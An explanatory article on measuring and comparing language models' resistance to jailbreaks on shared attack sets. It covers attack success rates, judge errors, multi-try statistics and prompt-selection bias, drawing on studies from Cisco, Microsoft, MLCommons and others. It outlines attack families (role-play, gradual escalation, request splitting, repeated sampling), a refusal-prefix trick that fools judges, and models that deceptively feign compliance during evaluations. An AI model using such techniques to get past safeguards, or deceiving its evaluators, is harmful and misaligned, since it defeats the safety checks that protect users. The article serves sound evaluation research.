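# Comparing the safety of language models on a shared attack set

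## What it means to compare models on a shared attack set

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as writing a threat against a named person or helping someone commit fraud. People keep finding ways around this training, and models differ a good deal in how often these attempts succeed. To measure that difference, researchers can send the same collection of hostile prompts, called a shared attack set, to every model and count how many attempts succeed on each.

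In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which are models whose developers offer access but keep the trained weights private. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 64.91% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

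### One prompt from start to finish

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. It includes both people improvising prompts by hand and programs that send thousands of them.

Suppose a red team wants to know whether a model will write a message that tricks someone out of a bank password. If the team asks outright, a current model will usually refuse. So the team tries a jailbreak, which rewords or frames the request to try to make the model comply. Role-play is one well-known family of jailbreaks. The team sends the finished prompt to the model under certain settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages) and the temperature (which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues,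 2026) writes this step as R = L(P; φ), where the system L takes the prompt P under the settings φ and produces the response R. The same prompt may draw a different response if the settings change.

A judge then decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain words, or another language model working from written criteria. Its mark J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the marks over all N attempts:

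$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i)$$

A lower percentage is safer. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts, so the 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 means that 44 responses scored 1 and 1,962 scored 0. A complete, usable fraud script and a clumsy half-answer both count as 1 if the judge accepts them, so a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which the model produced.

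A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker bases each new message on the model's replies and continues until the model complies or the attacker stops. "Shared" has a looser meaning for multi-turn attacks because two models can face the same goal and general strategy but will rarely receive the same messages after the first one.

### The model, the service and the product

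It also matters which system received the prompt, because a model's name can refer to the trained model alone, to the model as its developer serves it, or (loosely) to a product that another company has built on it.

In September 2026, for example, Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the model itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 is the version for the general public, with extra filters, which are separate programs or models that block harmful inputs or outputs. The filtering for hacking-related requests has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity, and then a separate language model decides whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. A tester who sends a hacking prompt to "Fable 5.1" may therefore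 be grading a response that Opus 4.8 wrote.

A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on such a service also adds its own system prompt, perhaps its own filter, and connections to account data. These additions can change how the model behaves under attack. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, handled harmful requests better on its chat site, claude.ai, than through the API (the interface that other companies' software uses) with no system prompt. Anthropic credited the safety instructions in the site's system prompt.

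Conley and Chang aim to measure the base configuration, meaning the model without an added system prompt, filter or application around it, and they state that their results do not describe finished products. For closed models, they may not fully isolate this configuration, because an outside tester can leave out the system prompt but cannot always see what the developer runs behind the API.

### Why developers' own figures do not compare

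Developers already publish their own safety results, usually in the system card or model card that accompanies a new model. A reader might hope to compare these results instead of using a shared attack set.

The jailbreak figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show the problem with comparing scores that different companies publish. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, ran them with its production safeguards off, and reported the share of attacks that each model refused. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors, but the prompts had been developed to work against those predecessors, and OpenAI itself says their lower scores are to be expected. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.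 If one company's scores are not comparable across its own system cards, they are even less likely to be comparable with another company's.

Other developers do not report the same quantity. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives the result of its automated text-safety test as a change of +0.10% against Gemini 3.0 Pro, which is not enough to calculate either model's rate. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate on its own prompts. Comparing a new model with the old one helps a developer decide whether to release it, but does little for a customer choosing between developers, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

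Even when everyone uses the same prompts, results can differ widely if each group keeps its own judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested roughly this situation in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They had 13 open models answer the prompts of five published safety benchmarks, kept one response per model and prompt, and scored those same responses with all five benchmarks' procedures. On one of the prompt sets, a strict procedure that looks for specific harmful detail marked about 12% of the responses unsafe. That prompt set's own procedure, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97%. The other three marked between 29% and 45%.

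A fair comparison of models has to hold both the prompts and the scoring fixed. A stricter judge can change the models' order as well as lower their rates. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings, the order was stable at the extremes, with Google's Gemma-2 among the three safest models under every combination of prompts and scoring. The middle was less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. These rankings already excluded the most lenient scoring procedure, which barely distinguished the models. Changing the prompts also changed the rates, though apparently by less. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for 26 small models on five test suites, where a model near the top of one suite could rank much lower on another.

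### History

The early large comparisons had no shared attack set. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk Anthropic's models into bad behavior. The workers attacked 12 versions, covering four types of model at three sizes each: a plain model; a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; a model that drafted 16 answers and showed only the two least harmful; and a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards the answers people prefer). The workers wrote all 38,961 attacks themselves, so no two versions faced the same ones, and the researchers relied on randomly assigning workers to versions to keep the comparison fair. On an automated harmlessness score, larger versions trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types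 showed no trend with size. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. People also didn't agree well on what counted as success. When reviewers re-marked a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement reached 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no version, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard evaluation for automated attacks. It counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers and found that the length of the response the model may generate, which nobody had standardized, could change the ASR by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixed that length, wrote 510 harmful behaviors for attackers to try to elicit, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. In November of that year, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford) tested 24 models on five existing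 benchmarks, including HarmBench, because neither the developers nor the benchmarks' makers had reported a result on any of the five for 13 of those models. Another of the five benchmarks reuses conversations from the 2022 crowdworker study as a fixed set of test items, as Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* records, so attacks that people improvised against one developer's models are now used to test other developers' models too.

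As of late 2026, models are compared in several ways. The HELM Safety leaderboard has grown to 81 models, but it sends HarmBench's requests directly, without the attack methods, and Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists that test as saturated, meaning it can do little to separate the best models. The industry consortium MLCommons has graded 39 systems on both ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks. It gave 35 of them a lower grade for jailbreak resistance, and it withheld the names of all the systems. Cisco's study reports both single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Some groups now use the effort an attack takes as their main measure instead of its success rate. FAR.AI estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for the UK AI Security Institute, compared models by the time needed to break them, which for some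 had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

### Descriptive, comparative and causal claims

People draw both strong and weak conclusions from attack success rates, often in the same paragraph. The safest conclusions only describe what happened on the prompts in the set. In Cisco's study, 18.10% of the single-turn prompts and 73.35% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Someone could dispute how the judge marked the responses, but the percentages follow directly from those marks.

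Comparing models on a shared attack set means finding which model did better on the same material, and on which part of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores where 1 is the best possible. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.98 on HarmBench and xAI's Grok-4 scores 0.40, while on the other four tests the two models are never more than 0.08 apart. So GPT-5 did better, almost entirely because of its HarmBench score.

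The claim "GPT-5 is safer" needs much more support than this one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why with a drug trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one, that is a fact about the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new drug better is also making a claim about patients who never enrolled, and is assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, side effects and cost aside. Similarly, a measured ASR estimates an underlying quantity, the estimand, such as the chance that an attack of a certain kind succeeds against the model. Two rates are evidence about which model is safer only if they estimate comparable quantities and those quantities are related to what people mean by safety.

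Causal claims are about why the rates differ. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on (in reasoning mode a model works through a problem before it answers), and the multi-turn ASR was 88.30% with the mode off and 43.47% with it on. That the rate was lower with reasoning on is a well-supported comparative claim, whereas saying that reasoning made the model safer would be a causal one. Conley and Chang call their analysis "comparative rather than causal" and mostly write that reasoning "is associated with" the drop, though in their summary they write that configuration flags "can move" the rate, which is closer to causal wording. The 2022 crowdworker study could better support causal claims because Ganguli and colleagues built their versions from the same family of language models, chose the safety measures themselves and assigned the attackers at random. Cisco had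 no such control over most of its 15 models, which come from five companies and differ in training data, size and safety training all at once.

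## Building the attack set and freezing the snapshot

Cisco couldn't control the models' training, but it chose what to send them, in what proportions and under what settings. These choices affect every rate in a study. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the results in very fine detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because reanalyzing existing logs wasn't enough.

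### From harm areas to a stored run

Building an attack set starts with deciding which harms count. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MLCommons consortium did this for its safety benchmark. A working group chose 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice, and defined acceptable and unacceptable responses. MLCommons then hired three suppliers to write new prompts in the voices of two kinds of user. One asks directly for something harmful, while the other knows a little about AI safety and puts the request in a misleading context. Neither is an expert who keeps adapting to the model's replies. The suppliers labelled each prompt with its persona, its original language and whether a language model had written any of it. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

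The official test set holds 1,000 prompts for each hazard, 12,000 in all. This choice gives every hazard equal weight in the overall score, so defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. A different mix would change a model's overall rate and could reverse the ranking of two models with different weak spots.

The prompts also have to ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that an earlier jailbreak comparison had presented as violations of the big providers' usage policies. One of the "adult content" prompts only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those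 successes may have been models answering reasonable questions.

Once the prompts have labels, the tester fixes the model versions and settings, sends the models every prompt and stores the responses. MLCommons wrote software that sends each prompt, collects the response, passes both to the judge and records the outcome in a journal of the run. Storing the responses as well as the judge's marks lets someone apply a different judge later, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did.

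### Cisco's design

Conley and Chang based their study on a fixed snapshot of attacks and outcomes that Cisco already held. The snapshot covers four OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano), five of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, three of Amazon's Nova models and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok appears twice, with reasoning on and off, so the "15 models" are 14 distinct models.

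Each of the 15 models received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090 trials. Cisco states in its blog summary of the study that it tested every model with the same prompt banks and the same harness (the software that runs the test), so there were about 15 times as many trials as different prompts.

The multi-turn part consists of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The average per model is roughly 97 conversations and 466 attacks. These numbers resemble the plan of Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes that study, which applied five strategies to each of 96 malicious goals, giving 480 combinations. The newer study may follow the same plan with some gaps, though Conley and Chang don't say so.

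Every single-turn prompt carries several labels:

- the mechanism of the attack, at three levels of detail (objective, technique and subtechnique) from Cisco's own taxonomy;
- the procedure, which is the template that shapes the prompt, such as a paraphrase or an impersonation;
- the content, as one of four broad categories and a narrower type such as hate speech or profanity.

Each multi-turn attack has labels for its strategy, harm category, conversation structure and number of turns. Conley and Chang compare five families of strategy: role-play, contextual ambiguity, reframing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. They left out a sixth because it had too few attacks per model. They use all these labels to sort results, not to make claims about what an attacker intends. Because one prompt has several labels, the same successful attack counts in several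 breakdowns. A high success rate for one procedure and a high rate for one content type may therefore come from the same few prompts.

The corpus also already contained the marks for success and failure. Conley and Chang added them up without judging any response again, so any errors in the original marks carry over into the rates. They refer readers to Cisco's separate evaluation methodology for the mix of human and automated judging and how well the judges agreed.

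### Equal numbers and identical prompts

Sending every model the same number of prompts means that no model's rate is less precise merely because the tester gave it fewer trials. (Precision also depends on the rate itself, so the margins of error still differ somewhat.)

A comparison can be unfair even when two models receive the same number of attacks, because one may get a harder mix. Suppose 10% of easy attacks and 50% of hard ones succeed against either model. If a tester sends the first model 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard attacks, 600 succeed, a rate of 30%. If the second model gets 500 easy and 1,500 hard attacks, 800 succeed, a rate of 40%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in mix.

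A tester can fix this by giving every model the same proportions of each kind of attack. Chang and colleagues sent each of their eight models 1,024 prompts, including 65 on malicious code. But two samples with the same proportions can still differ in difficulty, because labels capture only part of what makes a prompt hard to resist. Sending every model the same prompts removes this difference too, and permits a paired comparison, in which the analyst looks at the prompts that succeed against one model but not the other. Cisco's phrase "same prompt banks" most naturally means that all 15 models got the same 2,006 prompts, although a published table of results by prompt would settle whether they did.

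Testing every model on the same attack set is hard in practice. In *Mapping the Safety Gradient*, a study published by the company micro1, Fitoussy and Zhang (2025) had experts in fields such as chemistry, psychology and cybersecurity write prompts for five models. The paper reports that every model faced the same prompts, but it also reports 740 responses in total, with between 130 and 159 per model. The five counts would be equal if each model had answered each prompt once and the researchers had kept every answer.

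Responses can go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a timeout or an annotator discarding an unclear case, but they may not go missing at random. For example, if a provider's filter returns an error message instead of a refusal and the tester drops the errors, the model loses credit for attacks that failed.

Missing responses could change how the models rank. Suppose that the full set had 159 prompts and that a model with 130 responses gave 34 harmful ones, or 26%. Its true rate could be anywhere from 21%, if all 29 missing responses were harmless, to 40%, if all were harmful. Fitoussy and Zhang found harmful responses in 25.8% of cases for GPT-5 Auto, 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33.1% for Llama 4 Scout, so this many missing responses could change the order of all three. Claude Opus 4.1, at 10.8%, would still have a lower rate than Grok 4, at 57.7%, if both had 29 responses missing.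 Even if all of Claude's were harmful and all of Grok's were harmless, Claude would reach only 27% and Grok would fall only to 47%.

### Can adaptive conversations be matched?

In a multi-turn attack, two models soon receive different messages. A tester could keep the messages identical by recording an attack on one model and replaying the attacker's side to the others, but this would probably make the other models look safer than they would against an attacker who was reading their replies. The attacker's third message, for example, might argue with a refusal that the new model never gave. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which an attacker develops on the target system, from transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on another system and then reuses. A replayed conversation is therefore a direct attack on the first model but a transfer attack on the others.

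It makes more sense to keep the attacker fixed and let its messages vary. The tester can run the same attacking program against every model, with the same instructions, goals and strategies, and stop after the same number of turns. In Cisco's 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote and scored all the attacks, over conversations that averaged five to ten turns. A success rate from such a test estimates how often that particular attacker succeeds against each model within the turn limit.

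The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint advice from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, supports this approach, although it deals mainly with capability tests and excludes red teaming. It recommends always scoring every model the same way, but deciding whether to keep prompts and settings constant according to the goal. A tester who wants to know how models handle a particular prompt should keep it constant, but one who wants to know the best each model can do may need to adapt it, since a badly suited prompt reveals little. By the same reasoning, a fixed script is right for testing whether a known attack works on several models, while an adaptive attacker is better for finding out how far a determined person could get.

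So researchers can match adaptive attacks by procedure, though not by text. They can't compare models message by message, but they can still compare them goal by goal and strategy by strategy, provided that every model faced every combination. Cisco's multi-turn data do not quite meet this condition. Neither 6,986 nor 1,456 divides evenly by 15, the number of models, so the models cannot all have had the same number of attacks or conversations. Individual categories have gaps too. The categories that Conley and Chang highlight have 75 attacks each, or five per model on average, but the bomb-threat category has only 54.

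### Prompts chosen because they work

Conley and Chang write that Cisco's team curated the prompts to balance breadth with "high-ASR adversarial prompts", meaning ones that had often succeeded before. The team included difficult prompts for sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. This fits what Chang and colleagues recommended in 2025, which was to weight future sets towards the most successful techniques and threats, perhaps giving them 40 to 50% of the prompts.

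This is sensible for finding weaknesses, since a tester learns very little from a prompt that every model refuses. But it also means that a company can't infer from an 18% success rate that 18% of hostile messages to its chatbot will succeed, let alone 18% of all messages. Conley and Chang describe their category and procedure findings as properties of the curated set, not estimates of real-world frequency. Comparisons between harm areas are also less reliable. If the violent prompts are harder to resist than the privacy prompts, a higher success rate for violence may reflect the curators' choices more than any weakness in the models.

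Selection can also favor some models over others. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of beating either of two equally safe models, A and B. A tester runs them all on A and keeps the 100 or so that succeed as the shared attack set. If the tester reuses A's recorded responses, the attack success rate is 100% on A and about 10% on B. Running the prompts on A again would bring its rate down to about 10% too, because in this example A failed only by chance. But some real prompts beat A because of a weakness that B doesn't share, and a fresh run would not remove that part of the bias.

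Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on ordinary language tests. They took four sets of questions and removed those that simple classifiers could answer correctly with the help of one chosen model, called the adversary. They then tested 18 models on the remaining questions. Strong adversaries made the tests much harder for all the models. On one set, where most models had scored 80 to 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering. A model used as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, partly because their scores were now so close.

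The surviving questions were also the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most. The same could happen with attacks, since a prompt that "succeeds" unusually often may be a borderline request that is arguably fine to answer helpfully. Phang and colleagues studied small models from before chatbots were common, and none of their questions was a jailbreak, so the size of the effect may be different for attacks. The mechanism probably still applies, and it is the reason for OpenAI's caution about its older models' scores.

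The fairness of Cisco's comparison therefore depends a good deal on which models the high-ASR prompts had already worked against. If they were older open-weight models, the selection may have been roughly fair to all 15. If they included some of the 15, those models started at a disadvantage, which was larger if the final count also included the outcomes the team had used to choose the prompts. Conley and Chang do not say which was the case.

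One remedy is to write the prompts without targeting a particular model. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard whose top entries date from 2024, ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them from scratch with no specific model in mind. A member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and seen no responses made the final selection. The red teamers first practiced with 212 prompts on three products outside the leaderboard, and Scale AI excluded those prompts from the test.

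Even so, Scale AI concedes that its red teamers were still familiar with some models, having practiced mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. This could make those models look less safe if the red teamers knew their weaknesses especially well, or safer if the developers had already trained the models on similar attacks.

Prompts written without a target model also tend to be easier to resist. The five best models on Scale AI's leaderboard had between 8 and 16 serious violations in 1,000 prompts, with margins of error of 8 to 10, so their scores were barely distinguishable. The numbers were also low because the test counted only high-harm responses. As a compromise, Phang and colleagues suggest selecting difficult items using a varied group of models instead of one. This would keep the test hard and spread the disadvantage across those models, but it takes more resources, and the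 set would still contain a disproportionate number of disputed items.

### What the snapshot has to record

A fixed snapshot is only useful to others if they know what was in it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the U.S. standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to report the model version, the temperature, the system prompt and, if a language model is the judge, the judge's version and instructions. A comparison of models under attack needs a few more items.

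| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several versions |
| Endpoint (the service that received the prompts) | A cloud provider may apply filters that the developer's own service does not |
| Date of each run | A developer can change a closed service without renaming it |
| Sampling settings, including temperature and maximum response length | The same prompt can draw a different or longer response |
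| System prompt, even if there was none | Standing instructions can make a model refuse more or less |
| Judge's version and instructions | Another judge may mark the same response differently |
| Number of attempts per prompt | An attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries |
| For multi-turn attacks, the attacking model and the turn limit | A more capable or more patient attacker will probably succeed more often |

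The endpoint is easy to overlook. Some cloud services apply filters that a customer can't switch off, so the same model may resist more attacks on one service than on another, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained when they introduced Cisco's public leaderboard.

*Proprietary Problems* gives the models' names, Grok's reasoning setting, and the number of prompts and attacks, and it states that each single-turn prompt counts as one attempt. It omits dated model versions, endpoints, run dates, temperatures, and the identities of the judge and the multi-turn attacker. An outsider could therefore run a similar study but not repeat it exactly, and if the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the models or the method had changed.

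A complete record lets a second team follow the same procedure, but it doesn't guarantee identical results, because a model's choice of words is partly random. Chang and colleagues warn that repeating their 2025 tests might give different results, and they suggest sending each prompt three or five times to see how much the results vary.

### Public or private prompts

If the tester publishes the prompts, other people can find mistakes in them. The earlier jailbreak comparison released all 160 of its prompts, and without them Chouldechova and colleagues could not have shown that many of the "harmful" ones were not harmful. With a private set, readers have to trust the tester's word that the prompts were harmful, varied and fairly chosen. Cisco drew the prompts for its 2025 study from a proprietary database, so outsiders could not check them in the same way.

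Published prompts tend to end up in the training data of later models. A model may then refuse the familiar wording but still comply with a slightly different request, so its score improves more than its safety. Publishing jailbreaks that work also helps people who want to misuse the models, a risk that most test questions don't carry. Scale AI kept its figures on which tactics worked against which model off the public leaderboard and shared them with the developers instead.

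ISED proposes disclosing different amounts to different readers. The public would get a general description of the data and set-up, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more under suitable controls, and developers would learn the details of their own models' failures. ISED also recommends holding back part of every test set. It warns that this part probably has to be large, because a developer can use the published prompts to generate many similar ones and train on those.

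MLCommons does much of this already. It drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for developers to practice on and one for official grading. It published a tenth of the practice set, shares the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. Because the two sets should be equally difficult, a model that does clearly better on the practice set has probably overfitted to it. This approach seems better than full publication or full secrecy because outsiders can inspect a representative sample of the prompts, while grading uses prompts they have never seen.

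To test a closed model, however, the tester has to send even confidential prompts to a server that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and that company could keep a copy unless the terms of service forbid it. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set. If a model's results are noticeably worse on the new prompts, that suggests it had adapted to the old ones.

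## From responses to an attack success rate

A judge marks the stored responses, and the evaluators turn the marks into a percentage, the attack success rate. Two teams can get very different rates from similar responses, depending on how many tries they allow per goal and what they count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out conditions under which it makes sense to compare such rates.

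### What the rate estimates

They begin with a threat model, which in computer security is a description of what an attacker wants and is able to do. Theirs has three parts:

- the success criterion s, which defines the responses that count as undesirable;
- the goal distribution D, which covers the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is;
- the conditions C, such as the attacker's resources and whether the attacker can practice on the target model.

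If the attacker gets one try per request, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big]$$

Here α is the chance that a request P, picked at random from D, gets an undesirable response from the system L. Testers cannot observe α directly, so they use the attack set in place of D and the judge J in place of s, which gives the correct verdict on every response.

Many studies don't spell out their success criterion, s, although people can reasonably disagree about it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These attacks count as successes if the criterion is compliance, but not if it is usable harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) had people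 label thousands of responses for compliance, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be of the same kind, so that comparing them would make sense even if the tester knew both exactly. A study that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients it enrolls. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately estimate its own quantity. A study fails this requirement if its judge is harsher on one model's responses than on another's.

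A shared attack set helps with coherence, but an identical procedure can still produce an invalid comparison, for instance if one developer has trained its model on the test prompts. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs a single definition of toxicity but different prompts.

### One try or many

An ASR can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker eventually reaches. With one attempt per goal, these are the same number. With several, they can be far apart. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

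$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time (p = 0.01) therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed. Huang and colleagues had compared their new jailbreak method with GCG, an established automated attack, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success on 89% of prompts for the new method and 31% for GCG. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimization on each prompt and then drew a single response. For their own method, they drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to select one to send to the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response is harmful, while the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 is. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't show it. A fairer test would have given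 GCG 392 tries as well, using the intermediate versions of its attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per prompt under every setting. With one try, about 20% of attacks succeeded under nearly all the settings, and the rate rose only at the highest temperatures. With 49 tries, the rate climbed steadily as the settings allowed more randomness. The extra randomness had lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but for many others it had raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancel in the one-try average but not over 49 tries, because even a 3% chance per try becomes a 78% chance of at least one success.

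Changing the number of tries per prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A always complies with 20 prompts out of 100 and never with the other 80, while model B complies with every prompt 5% of the time. With one try per prompt, the expected ASR is 20% for A and 5% for B. With 50 tries, it is still 20% for A but 92% for B. Which model is safer depends on whether the attacker can keep trying, so one of these rates alone isn't enough to compare the models in both cases.

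Converting one kind of rate into the other is also risky. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from a company that makes red-teaming software, approximates the one-try rate as 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), where K is the number of tries, but warns that this assumes identical, independent tries. Model A's prompts are far from identical, so the formula turns its 50-try rate of 20% into a one-try rate of 0.45%, when the real one-try rate is 20%.

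Repeating an unmodified prompt can be a surprisingly strong attack. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries per prompt but tried the unmodified prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified prompts succeeded, while the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent that model the same 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, anyone who reports a many-try success rate for a jailbreak should show that it is higher than the rate for repeating the unmodified prompt the same number of times.

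Cisco counted each single-turn prompt as one attempt, so its single-turn rates measure success in one try for all 15 models. Its multi-turn rates measure something different because the attacker gets several messages. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% in single-turn attacks to 73.35% in multi-turn attacks, and part of that rise may come simply from the extra chances, apart from any benefit of adapting.

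### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of error, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successes. With one try per prompt, the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

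Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Promptfoo gives error rates that fit the example:

| Per 100 responses | System A (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) | System B (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge marks as successes | 38 | 45 |
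| Failed attacks that the judge marks as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

System A looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, even if it were reported separately for each system.

False positives distort the attack success rate most when real successes are rare. If only 2% of attacks really succeeded against system A, the same judge would report about 17%, and nearly all of those would be false positives. Cisco's 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that its judge made few false positives on that model, since many would have pushed the rate higher. The low rate is much weaker evidence that the judge missed few successes. If 2% of the 1,962 responses that the judge marked as failures were really successes, there would be 39 more successes, and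 the rate would nearly double to about 4%.

A judge's errors probably differ between models, partly because some models respond in unusual ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive style of harmless response that their judges often marked as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% versus 40%), while a ChatGPT judge gave it a higher one (64% versus 36%).

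*HarmBench* fixed the length of responses because the ASR fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this, since adding words to a harmful response would seldom make it harmless. If they are right, fixing the length makes the test more consistent but doesn't make the judge more accurate.

A refusal at the start of a harmful response can also mislead a judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, Gao (2026) took responses that both people and the judge had found harmful and added a sentence of refusal before the unchanged text. Three general chat models acting as judges then reversed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, while HarmBench's specially trained classifier did so in 0.4%. If a chat model is the judge, a model that tends to refuse before complying could therefore look safer than one that complies without comment.

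### How large the errors are

Gao also had the four judges mark the same 596 responses, which three people had each already labelled. The people labelled 45% of the responses harmful. The precision and recall that Gao reports imply an ASR of 53% for the HarmBench classifier and 36%, 8% and 3% for the three chat models. The chat models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge might do much better. But a study that reported only its judge's rate could have published any of these four numbers for the same responses.

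Comparing models requires knowing the judge's errors for each model separately, and few studies report them. Schwinn and colleagues come closest, with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On responses to plain harmful requests, the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier, which Gao found to be 90% accurate, ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Google's Gemma 27B. Guessing would have scored 50%, because Schwinn and colleagues had balanced the sample to contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

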